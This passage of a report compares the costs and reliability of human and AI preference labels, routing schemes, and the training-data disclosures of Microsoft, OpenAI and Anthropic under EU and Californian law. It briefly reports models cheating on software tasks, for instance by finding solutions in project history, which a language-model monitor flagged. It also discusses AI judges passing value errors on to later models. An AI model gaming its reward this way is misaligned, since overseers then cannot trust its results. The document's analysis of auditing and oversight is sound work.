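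This result is strange because the mixtures contained almost as many human examples as the $13,000 human dataset. Adding synthetic examples to the human ones made the model worse, although synthetic examples alone worked best. One possible reason is that the two sources taught conflicting styles. Summaries averaged 213 tokens after training on human data and 92 after synthetic data, but only 37 after a mixture.

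### What the experiment shows about value errors

The experiment is good evidence that synthetic data is the cheaper way to raise a small model's win rate. It is weak evidence against paying for human labels as a safeguard, because it covered only one generation and did not measure value error. In the toy model, the human share had little effect after one generation but a large one in the long run.

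The win rate could even hide a value error. If Qwen-3-32B and gpt-oss-20b both overrate confident arguments, training on the synthetic labels would instill that preference, and the final test would score it favorably. Banerjee and colleagues compared gpt-oss-20b with two human annotators, both co-authors, on 50 comparisons per task. It agreed with them 66–78% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other. With 50 comparisons, the margin of error is around 12 points, so a moderate bias shared by both models could easily go unnoticed.

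The result for mixtures may not apply to re-anchoring either, because the human and synthetic datasets differed in their prompts and answers as well as their labels. When people judge the newest model's own answers, the developer can combine their labels with an AI judge's without mixing two styles of writing.

The researchers also used small models and trained them with LoRA. Banerjee and colleagues caution that a stronger generator or judge might reach a higher ceiling or change the price at which human data catches up.

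### A budget for one million comparisons

The table prices several plans for one generation's preference data, using the helpfulness rates of $1.30 and $0.0102.

| Plan | Human labels | AI labels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI labels only | None | $10,200 | $10,200 |
| AI labels and an audit of 2,401 cases | $3,121 | $10,200 | $13,321 |
| 10% human share | $130,000 | $9,180 | $139,180 |
| 50% human share | $650,000 | $5,100 | $655,100 |
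| Human labels only | $1,300,000 | None | $1,300,000 |

An audit of 2,401 random cases measures how often the judge and people disagree, with a margin of error of at most two percentage points. Using five raters per case instead of one, or running a separate audit of the same size for each of five subjects, would bring the total cost to about $15,600. Either is still much cheaper than a 10% human share, but an audit only measures the error, and the developer has to pay again to correct it.

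#### Cheaper people and more expensive models

The ratio of about 130 to 1 between human and AI prices does not always hold. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports about $0.083 per human label and $0.001 per GPT-5.2 label for finding hate speech in TikTok comments, but classifying a short comment is easier than comparing two long answers. For preference pairs, *Skywork-Reward-V2* estimates $0.10–$0.70 per human label. At that price, labeling 10% of a million pairs would cost $10,000–$70,000. Some of the annotators were unpaid authors, so the estimate may be too low for a developer who pays everyone.

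AI labels can also be expensive. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) estimates that labelling an example costs at most $0.0025 with a model that researchers run themselves, but about $0.36 with GPT-5.2 Pro. Three crowdworkers together cost £0.41 per example. If an AI judge costs $0.36 per comparison, labelling a million comparisons costs $360,000. Replacing 10% of those labels with human ones at $1.30 each raises the bill by only about a quarter, to $454,000. The relative cost of including human labels therefore depends heavily on which AI judge the developer uses.

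#### Expert labels

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 51 practising lawyers compare AI-written legal work for *JudgmentBench*. They valued the lawyers' time at $125 an hour for those recruited through a data company and $1,000 an hour for those at large law firms. Some of the lawyers worked for free, so these rates are estimates of what the time was worth. The median comparison took 1.92 minutes, which comes to about $4 at the lower rate and $32 at the higher one.

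| Human labels for one million comparisons | Crowdworker, $1.30 | Lawyer, $4 | Lawyer, $32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit of 2,401 cases | $3,121 | $9,604 | $76,832 |
| 10% human share | $130,000 | $400,000 | $3.2 million |
| 50% human share | $650,000 | $2 million | $16 million |

Careful expert judgments would probably cost more than these prices. Two minutes is very little time to compare two pieces of legal work, so the lawyers may have relied on shortcuts. Yang and colleagues estimate that about two-thirds of the lawyers' advantage over guessing was associated with answer length. This may not be a bias, since the longer answers may have been better. Still, a lawyer's choice matched the majority choice of the other lawyers only 66.2% of the time.

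The instructions allowed up to 20 minutes per comparison, and judging whether a moral argument skips a step could easily take that long. At $125 an hour, a 20-minute label would cost about $42, and an audit of 2,401 such cases about $100,000. A developer could save money by using experts only where they matter most and crowdworkers for the rest. Expert labels for 300 moral dilemmas, for example, would cost $12,500.

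### Costs outside the label price

#### Delay

*Skywork-Reward-V2* used fewer than 20 trained annotators, who produced about 2,000–3,000 labels a week over roughly nine months. At that pace, an audit of 2,401 cases would take about a week. Labeling 10% of a million comparisons would take 33–50 weeks, and labeling 50% would take more than three years. Collecting labels that slowly would defeat the purpose of re-anchoring, since they would describe a model that the developer had already replaced. Hiring more annotators shortens the wait but makes recruitment and supervision harder.

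#### Rater management

*Scalable Data Paradigms for Steering General-Purpose Language Models* (Wang, 2025) describes how the MultiPref dataset was collected. Annotators earned $15–$20 an hour, depending on expertise, and only about 35% of applicants passed the qualification test. The researchers collected 41,844 judgments, then dropped comparisons that either the human majority or GPT-4 had called a tie. That left 7,531 comparisons, so they had paid for about 5.6 judgments per usable comparison. The price per usable training example can therefore be much higher than the price per label.

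#### Record keeping

None of these studies estimates the cost of provenance records. Storage should cost almost nothing, since 1,000-character records for a million comparisons take up about one gigabyte. Labour is probably the main expense, because engineers have to change every script that copies, filters or rewrites an example so that the script preserves the parent entries. Staff may also have to ask outside suppliers for information the suppliers never kept. Most of this labour cost is fixed, so the cost per example falls as the datasets grow.

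#### Lost capability

Excluding synthetic data can make a model worse as well as more expensive. In Banerjee and colleagues' summarisation test, a developer who used only human data would have paid $13,000 for a Llama model with a win rate 13 points lower than synthetic data costing $1,000 or less could achieve.

Using human labels instead of AI labels can also make a reward model less accurate. Wang compared reward models trained on human labels with others trained on GPT-4's labels for the same answers. RewardBench tests how often a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score. The models trained on human labels scored 6–13 points lower on three of four datasets. On the fourth, HelpSteer2, they scored about 7 points higher, perhaps because its makers had filtered out comparisons on which raters disagreed.

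The loss from excluding good model-written answers is another reason to apply a cap to preference labels rather than all training data.

### Routing comparisons to people or AI

*Routing* means deciding for each comparison whether a person or an AI judge should label it. Wang describes HyPER ("hybrid preference router"), which learns from MultiPref because that dataset has both human and GPT-4 labels for every comparison.

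1. The researchers tagged each comparison with features such as its subject, any safety concern and how similar the two answers were.
2. They made 200 versions of the dataset, with human labels on a different selection of comparisons in each and GPT-4 labels on the rest.
3. They trained a reward model on each version and scored it on RewardBench.
4. They fitted a formula that predicts this score from the number of human-labelled comparisons with each tag.
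5. For a new dataset, HyPER simulates 500 ways of dividing the work and picks the one with the highest predicted score.

| Dataset | Human share in the best mix | Score with human labels only | Score with AI labels only | Score with the best mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 37.4% | 60.4 | 66.5 | 70.6 |
| HelpSteer2 | 69.6% | 72.4 | 65.8 | 79.7 |
| AlpacaFarm | 67.2% | 55.0 | 60.9 | 66.8 |
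| ChatArena | 23.0% | 59.0 | 71.6 | 72.2 |

The best mix of human and AI labels beat either source alone every time, and for most budgets HyPER also did better than randomly choosing the same number of comparisons for people to label. Human labels tended to help most with moderate cases, such as somewhat similar answers or prompts that raised a moderate safety concern. This may be because easy cases don't need a person and very hard ones are as difficult for people as for AI.

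By contrast, Banerjee and colleagues found that mixtures do worse. The most likely explanation for the difference is that HyPER changed only who labelled each pair, while their mixtures also combined different prompts and answers.

The benefits were much smaller on other tests. When the reward models had to pick the best of 16 answers to tasks such as mathematics and coding, the routed mix beat the better pure source by 1.1 points on MultiPref and 0.2 on both HelpSteer2 and AlpacaFarm, but scored 1.1 points lower on ChatArena. The differences were also small when language models were trained with DPO. HyPER chose its mixes for their predicted RewardBench scores, so these other tests are probably a better guide to its general value, although none of them measured value errors.

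HyPER isn't necessarily cheap either. If the same shares of human labels were best for a million comparisons, those labels would cost between $299,000 and $905,000. Wang tested only about 7,000 comparisons per dataset and left larger datasets to future work.

#### Routing by suspected error

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) reports matching fully human labelling with only 6–7% as many human labels. At that rate, the human labels for a million comparisons would cost $78,000–$91,000. An AI judge labels every comparison, and a reward model learns from those labels. When the reward model strongly contradicts a label, the label is probably wrong, so the method reverses it automatically. People label the next most doubtful group, and the process repeats.

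This method works if the judge's errors are exceptions to an otherwise sound pattern. If the judge consistently preferred confident arguments, the reward model would learn that preference, and the method would treat many of the mistaken labels as reliable. It might even reverse a correct label because the judge had, unusually, picked the hedged argument. Xu and colleagues have people check less than 0.1% of the data, sampled from the labels that look most reliable, but this check is meant to catch severe disagreement, not a moderate bias.

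Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, use other models to find doubtful labels. Their method also gives priority to individuals whose preferences AI predicts poorly and to groups that the developer considers important. It estimates the error in each AI label as

s = μ(1 − p)² + (1 − μ)p²

where p is the AI judge's probability that a person prefers answer A and μ is the average probability from three other models. Suppose the judge gives the confident argument a 95% chance. If the other models say 50%, s is about 0.45 and a person will probably see the comparison. If they also say 95%, s is only about 0.05, so an error that all the models share stays at the back of the queue.

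With simulated human labels on 20% of comparisons, this method closed 75–86% of the gap between models trained only on AI labels and models trained only on correct labels in how well they predicted preferences. The labels came from personas with synthetic preferences, and real raters might be less consistent.

#### Using human labels to guide AI labels

Human judgments can also improve the labels an AI gives. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, an AI judge labelled comparisons with the help of similar examples that people had already labelled. Over eight rounds of filtering and correction, the reward model's average benchmark score rose from about 70 to 83. Without human guidance, it reached only about 75. Human labels made up a couple of percent of the final dataset.

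This is encouraging for developers with small budgets, and it suggests that a little well-chosen human data can raise the limit that Banerjee and colleagues found for synthetic data. But an AI judge that imitates human examples would also imitate the raters' mistakes, so a few careless labels could affect many others.

### Whether routing leaves a random sample

Human labels from a router usually can't also serve as an audit because, as with targeted review, the cases aren't a random sample. If the AI judge disagreed with people on 35% of the 200,000 comparisons routed to them and on 10% of the other 800,000, an estimate based only on the routed cases would put the disagreement rate at 35% when the true rate is 15%.

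Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HyPAC*, build a random check into the routing. A fast model handles the cases with the least uncertainty, a slower reasoning model takes the next group, and people label the rest. To decide where the boundaries should lie, the developer does the following:

1. Each case in a calibration set has a known probability of going to a person, whatever its uncertainty.
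2. For every possible pair of boundaries, the developer uses these human labels to estimate the error rate and adds a safety margin.
3. The developer picks the cheapest pair whose estimate, including the margin, stays below a chosen limit.

On a set of mathematics problems, this approach cut costs by 78.51% compared with human labelling alone and kept the error below 5%. Zeng and colleagues tested it on problems in mathematics, coding and general knowledge, not on preferences, and treated the human answers as correct. The 5% limit also applies only to the average error, so if moral dilemmas made up 2% of a dataset, the judge could be wrong about all of them without exceeding it.

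Any developer can get a similar check by setting aside a random sample before routing starts. A sample of 2,401 cases, at $1.30 per label, would add about 2.4% to the cost of a 10% human share. Alternatively, the developer could choose the whole 10% share at random, but would then give up any improvement from routing. Having the AI judge label those 100,000 comparisons too would cost $1,020, and its rate of disagreement with people would have a margin of error of about 0.3 percentage points.

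A compromise would be to choose 10,000 of the human-labelled comparisons at random, which gives a margin of error of about one percentage point, and let the router choose the other 90,000. The random comparisons that the router would have left to AI also show how much error remains in the AI-labelled part of the dataset.

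## What AI companies do and disclose

Companies publish little about how they label and check their training data, so it is hard to tell how far they have adopted any of the four safeguards. Most of the evidence comes from voluntary technical reports and from the training-data summaries that EU and Californian laws now require. Microsoft has published both for MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model that it announced in June 2026 and promoted partly on the quality of its records.

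### Microsoft's records for MAI-Thinking-1

Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes the model's datasets as "clean, traceable, and enterprise-grade" and rules out distillation from other companies' models. The technical report, *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), supports much of this for pre-training. The company trained its base model on 30 trillion tokens of public and licensed text and chose not to add any text generated by language models. It scored web pages with an AI-text detector, and staff found and removed websites with a lot of AI-written content. It also left out public machine-learning datasets and the Hugging Face site, where faults can spread between datasets. It then reused text from the same collection for a further 3.55 trillion tokens of training, with more mathematics and code.

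Some AI-written text probably remains, since no detector is perfect and Microsoft promises only "an effort" to remove it. Models also helped decide which human text to keep. Language models graded some documents for quality, and Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, a small model from Alibaba, helped find documents with nearly the same content. When models extracted text from web pages, they could delete passages but not add any. Such selection is much less direct than distillation, but it can still pass on a preference, as in the experiments on logit-linear selection.

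#### Model-generated data after pre-training

After pre-training, Microsoft relied heavily on its own models' outputs:

1. It trained three specialist models with reinforcement learning. One learned science, mathematics and competitive programming, one learned to use tools and write software, and one learned to be helpful and safe.
2. When a run failed or a better base model became available, it used *self-distillation*. It collected about a million of a specialist's successful answers, with their reasoning, and fine-tuned an earlier checkpoint on them. Reinforcement learning then continued from there.
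3. It fine-tuned a single model on answers from all three specialists.
4. A short final round of reinforcement learning improved safety and style.

One stated purpose of self-distillation is to carry progress over to "the next generation of models". It could also carry over errors in a model's values. Microsoft can filter out answers that exploit known weaknesses in the scoring, but this doesn't help with weaknesses nobody has noticed. The risk is lower in mathematics, where the final answer can be checked, than in helpfulness, where another model often supplies the score.

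Microsoft also used *synthetic environments*, which simulate settings such as a travel-booking service and include tools, a database and tasks. Its models generated more than 150 environments and 130,000 tasks from plain-English descriptions. An AI judge split each task into parts and graded each part separately, so models could supply both the tasks and the standards for judging them.

The company's principle that capabilities should be "learned, not inherited" therefore mainly rules out inheriting them from other companies' models. The company's own specialist models learned their skills through trial and error, but its final model learned partly by imitating those specialists.

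Microsoft AI's *Data Summary for MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), its EU filing, confirms that internal checkpoints generated data for post-training. It is less clear about how people and models divided the work. It states in one place that models generated all the answers used for fine-tuning, but in another it describes adding model-written reasoning to answers that people had written. The first statement comes in a passage about user conversations, so it may not apply to all the data. A provenance record with separate entries for the answer and the reasoning would remove the ambiguity.

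The filing also gives July 2026 as the latest date of data collection, a month after Microsoft announced the model. The version that went on sale in the EU in August may therefore have had more training than the version described in the technical report.

Microsoft AI's *Data Summary for MAI-Cyber-1-Flash* (2026), dated 27 July, names MAI-Code-1-Flash as that model's parent and MAI-Thinking-1 as the model before that. Outsiders can therefore trace the lineage of these models, but not of the examples used to train them. According to Microsoft AI's *MAI Code 1 Flash Data Card*, the developers of MAI-Code-1-Flash prioritized synthetic software tasks, along with public code and technical documents.

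#### Why Microsoft emphasises provenance

Microsoft argues that a developer who can't account for what shaped a model can't fully understand its behaviour or reliably improve it. This is close to the safety argument for provenance records. The company also thinks a model that imitates another is harder to steer, because it is tied to the original's design choices.

*Microsoft Strikes Out on Its Own* reports that the company's earlier Phi models learned from OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5. In April 2026, the two companies loosened their partnership, which gave Microsoft more commercial reason to build models without OpenAI's help. Microsoft's June announcement lists self-sufficiency as one of three guiding principles and presents the model as ready for business customers, who may worry about legal risks in the training data.

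Microsoft's legal claims were also stronger than the technical report supports. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, quoted Microsoft as saying it had used "clean and commercially licensed data", but pointed out that the technical report describes a crawl of the public web. The version of the announcement updated on 8 June doesn't include the word "licensed". ComplexDiscovery's *Microsoft's first reasoning model arrives with a provenance pitch* warns that publicly available text is not necessarily licensed.

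A company worried about copyright has reason to record where its human text came from, and one worried about depending on competitors has reason to exclude their models' outputs. Neither concern gives a company much reason to record which version of its own AI judge labelled each comparison. Microsoft may keep such records internally, but it has not described any.

### Training-data summaries in the EU

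Since 2 August 2025, developers who release a new general-purpose AI model in the EU have had to publish a summary of its training content. For models released earlier, the deadline is August 2027. On 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rule with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Developers must publicly summarize their training content using the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The template covers every stage of training, explicitly including alignment and fine-tuning. Synthetic data includes AI feedback used in reinforcement learning and model outputs used for distillation. Developers must name the models on the market that produced their synthetic data and give some information about any others. Human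 labels that a developer commissioned go in a separate section for other sources. A carefully completed summary would therefore show whether people, models or both had judged the answers used in training.

The training-data summaries required by the European Commission would not show how many judgments came from humans and how many from AI. The Commission does not require "the exact mix and composition of data sources". For text, developers tick one of three size ranges, the largest being anything above 10 trillion tokens. A company could replace all its human preference labels with AI labels and still tick the same box, so outsiders can't use these summaries to check whether it respects a cap on synthetic data.

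Two other rules make some of a model's influence on training data harder to see. Developers don't have to report models that only cleaned or enriched data, so an AI quality filter may not appear in the synthetic-data section. And if a developer downloads a public dataset whose labels came from an AI judge, it reports the dataset as publicly available data rather than as synthetic data.

The Commission wanted the summaries to help copyright holders and people whose personal data companies had used, and to support research and competition, while protecting trade secrets. A summary can meet those aims without helping anyone trace where a mistaken value came from.

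#### Three filings compared

| | MAI-Thinking-1 | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of summary | 12 August 2026 | 23 July 2026 | 30 July 2026 |
| Date of EU release | 12 August 2026 | 23 July 2026 | 11 December 2025 |
| Named sources of synthetic data | Checkpoints of MAI-Base-1 | None | GPT-5, o-series and GPT-4 family |
| Unnamed sources | Internal teachers and graders | Language, vision-language and speech-to-text models, some of them unreleased Anthropic models | Specialised internal and third-party models |
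| Data listed under "other sources" | None | Physical texts | Data created by OpenAI, its vendors and professionals |
| Synthetic share | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists types of models, although the template calls for the models' names. Almost any large developer could give the same answer. If people found a fault in an earlier Claude model, the summary would not help them find out whether Opus 5 had learned from that model.

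OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is more informative. OpenAI explains that earlier models generated some of GPT-5.2's training data, although GPT-5.2 is not a fine-tuned version of an earlier model. This is public evidence that a leading model was trained on outputs from at least three earlier groups of models. However, the label "GPT-4 family" covers many versions, and OpenAI doesn't distinguish models that wrote answers from models that judged them. An outsider who knew that one version of GPT-4 overrated confident arguments could conclude only that GPT-5.2 might have learned from that version.

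The template also has a place for links to the named models' own summaries, where these exist, but OpenAI provides none, so readers can trace the data back only one step. Its summary for GPT-5.2 is dated more than seven months after the model's EU release, although the Commission expects publication by the release date.

Human preferences are hard to find in these documents. Microsoft states that it used no data from the "other sources" category, where the template puts commissioned human labels. Yet according to its technical report, it trained its reward model entirely on preferences from human annotators. It may have counted these preferences as private third-party data, or decided that the summary doesn't need to cover a reward model's data. Anthropic mentions "preference data" without stating whether people or models supplied it.

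#### How complete the summaries are

The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin has tracked the summaries using a method developed in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). The method gives each summary one grade for transparency, meaning how the developer presents the information, and another for usefulness to people who need it.

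Five days after enforcement began, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported grades for the 38 summaries it had evaluated. The grades were mostly C for transparency and C− to D for usefulness. The researchers had trouble finding many of the documents and criticised vague wording, including in the sections on synthetic data. The count of 20 missing summaries was a preliminary estimate, not a finding by the regulator, and it isn't always clear which models need their own summary.

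The threat of fines probably helped persuade companies to publish summaries of their training data. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (December 2025) reported that no meaningful summaries had appeared for GPT-5, Gemini 3 or Mistral's newest models. AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* later counted 80 summaries and listed 46 models without one.

The lab also scores each part of a summary out of 100. These are some of the results for synthetic and other data in AI Accountability Lab's *Overview of Quality Assessment Findings*:

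| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad (PleIAs) | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 89 | 70 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 78 | 58 |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 62 | 58 |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 51 | 41 |
| Mistral Large 3 (Mistral) | 26 | 0 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 15 | 0 |

PleIAs, which helped to build the fully synthetic SYNTH corpus, has a perfect transparency score, so a developer can use a lot of synthetic data and be open about it. But even when a developer scores high, outsiders may still be unable to check a cap on synthetic data or trace a judge. OpenAI scored 89 without disclosing what share of its data is synthetic, and the AI Accountability Lab notes in its assessment of the later GPT-5.5 that the models behind the synthetic data can't necessarily be identified.

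### California's disclosure law

California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to publish a high-level summary of their training data, including its sources, whether it contains copyrighted material and when they collected it. The law requires less disclosure about synthetic data than the EU template does. Developers must disclose whether they used synthetic data, but they do not have to disclose which models produced it or how much they used. They may also explain its purpose.

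Microsoft appears to have written one document for both the EU and California laws. In its EU filing, the company answers several questions that are on California's list but not in the EU template, such as when it first used the dataset and why it needed synthetic data. It says people could not have supplied enough training data of the required kind. This reason matters because a company that uses models to make up for scarce human data will struggle to meet a strict cap on synthetic data.

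In December 2025, Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued to block the law, arguing that it would force the company to reveal trade secrets and would violate its right to free speech. xAI has nevertheless published training-data summaries under the EU rules. Companies could make the same arguments against a stronger law that required them to publish the exact share of their training data that is synthetic.

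### Stated limits on synthetic data

Microsoft's decision to use no model-generated text in pre-training is the closest thing to a cap in these documents, though some AI-written web pages may have been included.

Microsoft states no limit for post-training. It does publish the mixture it used to combine the three specialists into one model:

| Type of training data | Share of examples | Share of tokens |
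|---|---|---|
| Science, mathematics and coding | 56% | 89% |
| Tool use and software tasks | 11% | 9% |
| Helpfulness and safety | 33% | 2% |

The specialists generated the answers in all three rows. Helpfulness and safety make up a third of the examples but only 2% of the tokens, because answers to math problems contain long reasoning. The data most likely to teach values would therefore barely count toward a cap measured in tokens.

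The synthetic share would be even smaller as a percentage of all training data. If this mixture contained 100 billion tokens, for example, adding it to the 33.55 trillion tokens of earlier training would make it about 0.3% of the total. A company could truthfully advertise a synthetic share below 1% even if models had written every answer in this stage.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic states a cap in its filing. Anthropic's 2022 paper on constitutional AI gave exact numbers of human and AI comparisons, but its 2026 filing gives none. Either company could have an internal limit, for all of training or just for preference labels, but the public has no way of knowing.

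### New human judgments

Companies still collect human preferences. Microsoft hired annotators through several vendors to compare groups of answers and score each one from 1 to 5, and used only these judgments to train its reward model. Annotators also rated answers the language model produced during reinforcement learning, which helped Microsoft test the reward model on current outputs. This resembles part of human re-anchoring, but Microsoft doesn't state how many judgments it collected, how old they were or whether it will collect new ones for the next generation of models.

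Anthropic's weekly updates and Meta's six rounds for Llama 3 are better documented, but neither company committed to a schedule for later generations. Microsoft also reuses a curated set of prompts from earlier data generations in its safety training, to teach the model not to refuse acceptable requests.

#### How much influence human preferences have

A reward model trained only on human preferences doesn't mean that people control the final reward. Microsoft combines its scores with those of AI judges and automatic checks, and the order in which it applies them matters:

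- **Safety:** If an AI safety judge decides that an answer breaks the company's policy, the answer receives the lowest possible reward, whatever the human-trained reward model predicts.
- **Following instructions:** Automatic checks and AI judges come first. The reward model affects training only when all the answers to a prompt tie on those earlier scores.
- **Style:** AI judges look for specific faults, while the reward model contributes a general preference. It also counteracts the AI judges' tendency to favour longer answers.

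Microsoft had a good reason to let the safety judge override the reward model. In one check, the reward model scored 87.8% of the answers classified as breaking safety policy at 3 or higher. Without the override, training could have rewarded many of those answers.

But the override also prevents human preferences from correcting the safety judge when it wrongly rejects an acceptable answer. In the toy model's terms, the human weight is zero whenever the judge detects a violation, even though all the reward model's training data came from people. A company that reported only the human share of its preference labels would mislead readers about how much influence human judgments have.

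Speed is one reason to use AI judges. Microsoft calls them a fast way to change a model's behaviour because it doesn't have to wait for new human data and retrain the reward model.

#### What companies buy from human-data vendors

Supplying human data to AI companies is a large business. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Surge AI, which provides human raters and experts, had revenue of more than $1 billion in 2024, compared with $870 million for its rival Scale AI. Mercor, which recruits professionals such as lawyers and doctors, announced in October 2025 that it was paying its contractors more than $1.5 million a day, equivalent to about $550 million a year.

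These totals don't show how much companies spend on preferences. Vendors also sell written answers, difficult problems, tests and *rubrics*, which are lists of criteria that an AI judge can use to grade an answer. Microsoft's documents mention purchases of several kinds:

- Preference ratings for the reward model
- Expert-written prompts with complicated instructions
- Prompts designed to provoke harmful answers
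- Science questions and programming problems
- Ratings of the finished model against a competitor's

Only comparing answers directly renews the preferences used in training. OpenAI reports that experienced professionals created examples of real office work for GPT-5.2, but doesn't state how much of its vendors' work consisted of comparing answers. For its earlier o3 model, OpenAI mentioned data from "human trainers and researchers", but the Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* found the company's description of how it acquired data unclear.

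A rough calculation suggests that simple comparisons account for only a small part of the spending. Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2. They would have cost about $1.8 million at $1.30 each, or about $45 million at $32 each, the estimated price of a lawyer's comparison. Surge AI's revenue alone was more than 20 times that $45 million. This is weak evidence, because newer models may need many more comparisons and Surge AI has several customers. Still, a company could spend heavily on human experts without collecting many new preferences.

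An expert rubric can influence far more data than a preference label does. A philosopher could write one criterion that penalises unjustified confidence, and an AI judge could apply it to a million answers. Updating rubrics for each model generation might renew human judgment in the training data with little human work, as long as the judge applies them correctly. A badly written criterion would affect just as many answers. Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI reports how often people revise the rubrics its judges use.

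### Checks on AI judges

Microsoft describes several checks on its automatic scoring, but none is a random human audit, which would measure an AI judge's error. The closest is the comparison that produced the 87.8% figure. Microsoft calls it an audit and reports a correlation of only 0.293 between a safety score and whether answers were classified as complying with policy. It doesn't say that people classified the answers, and its AI safety judges do the same task in training. The result may therefore show that two automatic scores disagree, without showing which is right.

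While training a model on software tasks, Microsoft used a language model to flag answers obtained by cheating, for instance by finding the solution in a project's history. People then reviewed the flagged answers, and the company used their findings to close several loopholes. A review of only flagged answers can't show how many cheating answers the monitor missed.

The annotators who rated answers from reinforcement learning provided a human check on current outputs. Their ratings tested the reward model but not the AI judges that could overrule it. Microsoft doesn't publish how often the reward model matched the annotators' ratings.

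Surge AI's raters also compared the finished MAI-Thinking-1 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 1,276 tasks and, according to Microsoft AI, preferred MAI-Thinking-1 overall. That is enough tasks to detect a moderate difference in overall preference, but the comparison wouldn't reveal a fault that the raters liked, such as excessive confidence.

The EU filings from Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI contain no audit results for AI judges, and the template doesn't require any. The trade-secret argument for withholding such results is weaker than it is for a list of datasets. A company could publish the size of its random sample and how often people disagreed with the judge on each broad subject without revealing where it got its data or how it trained the model.
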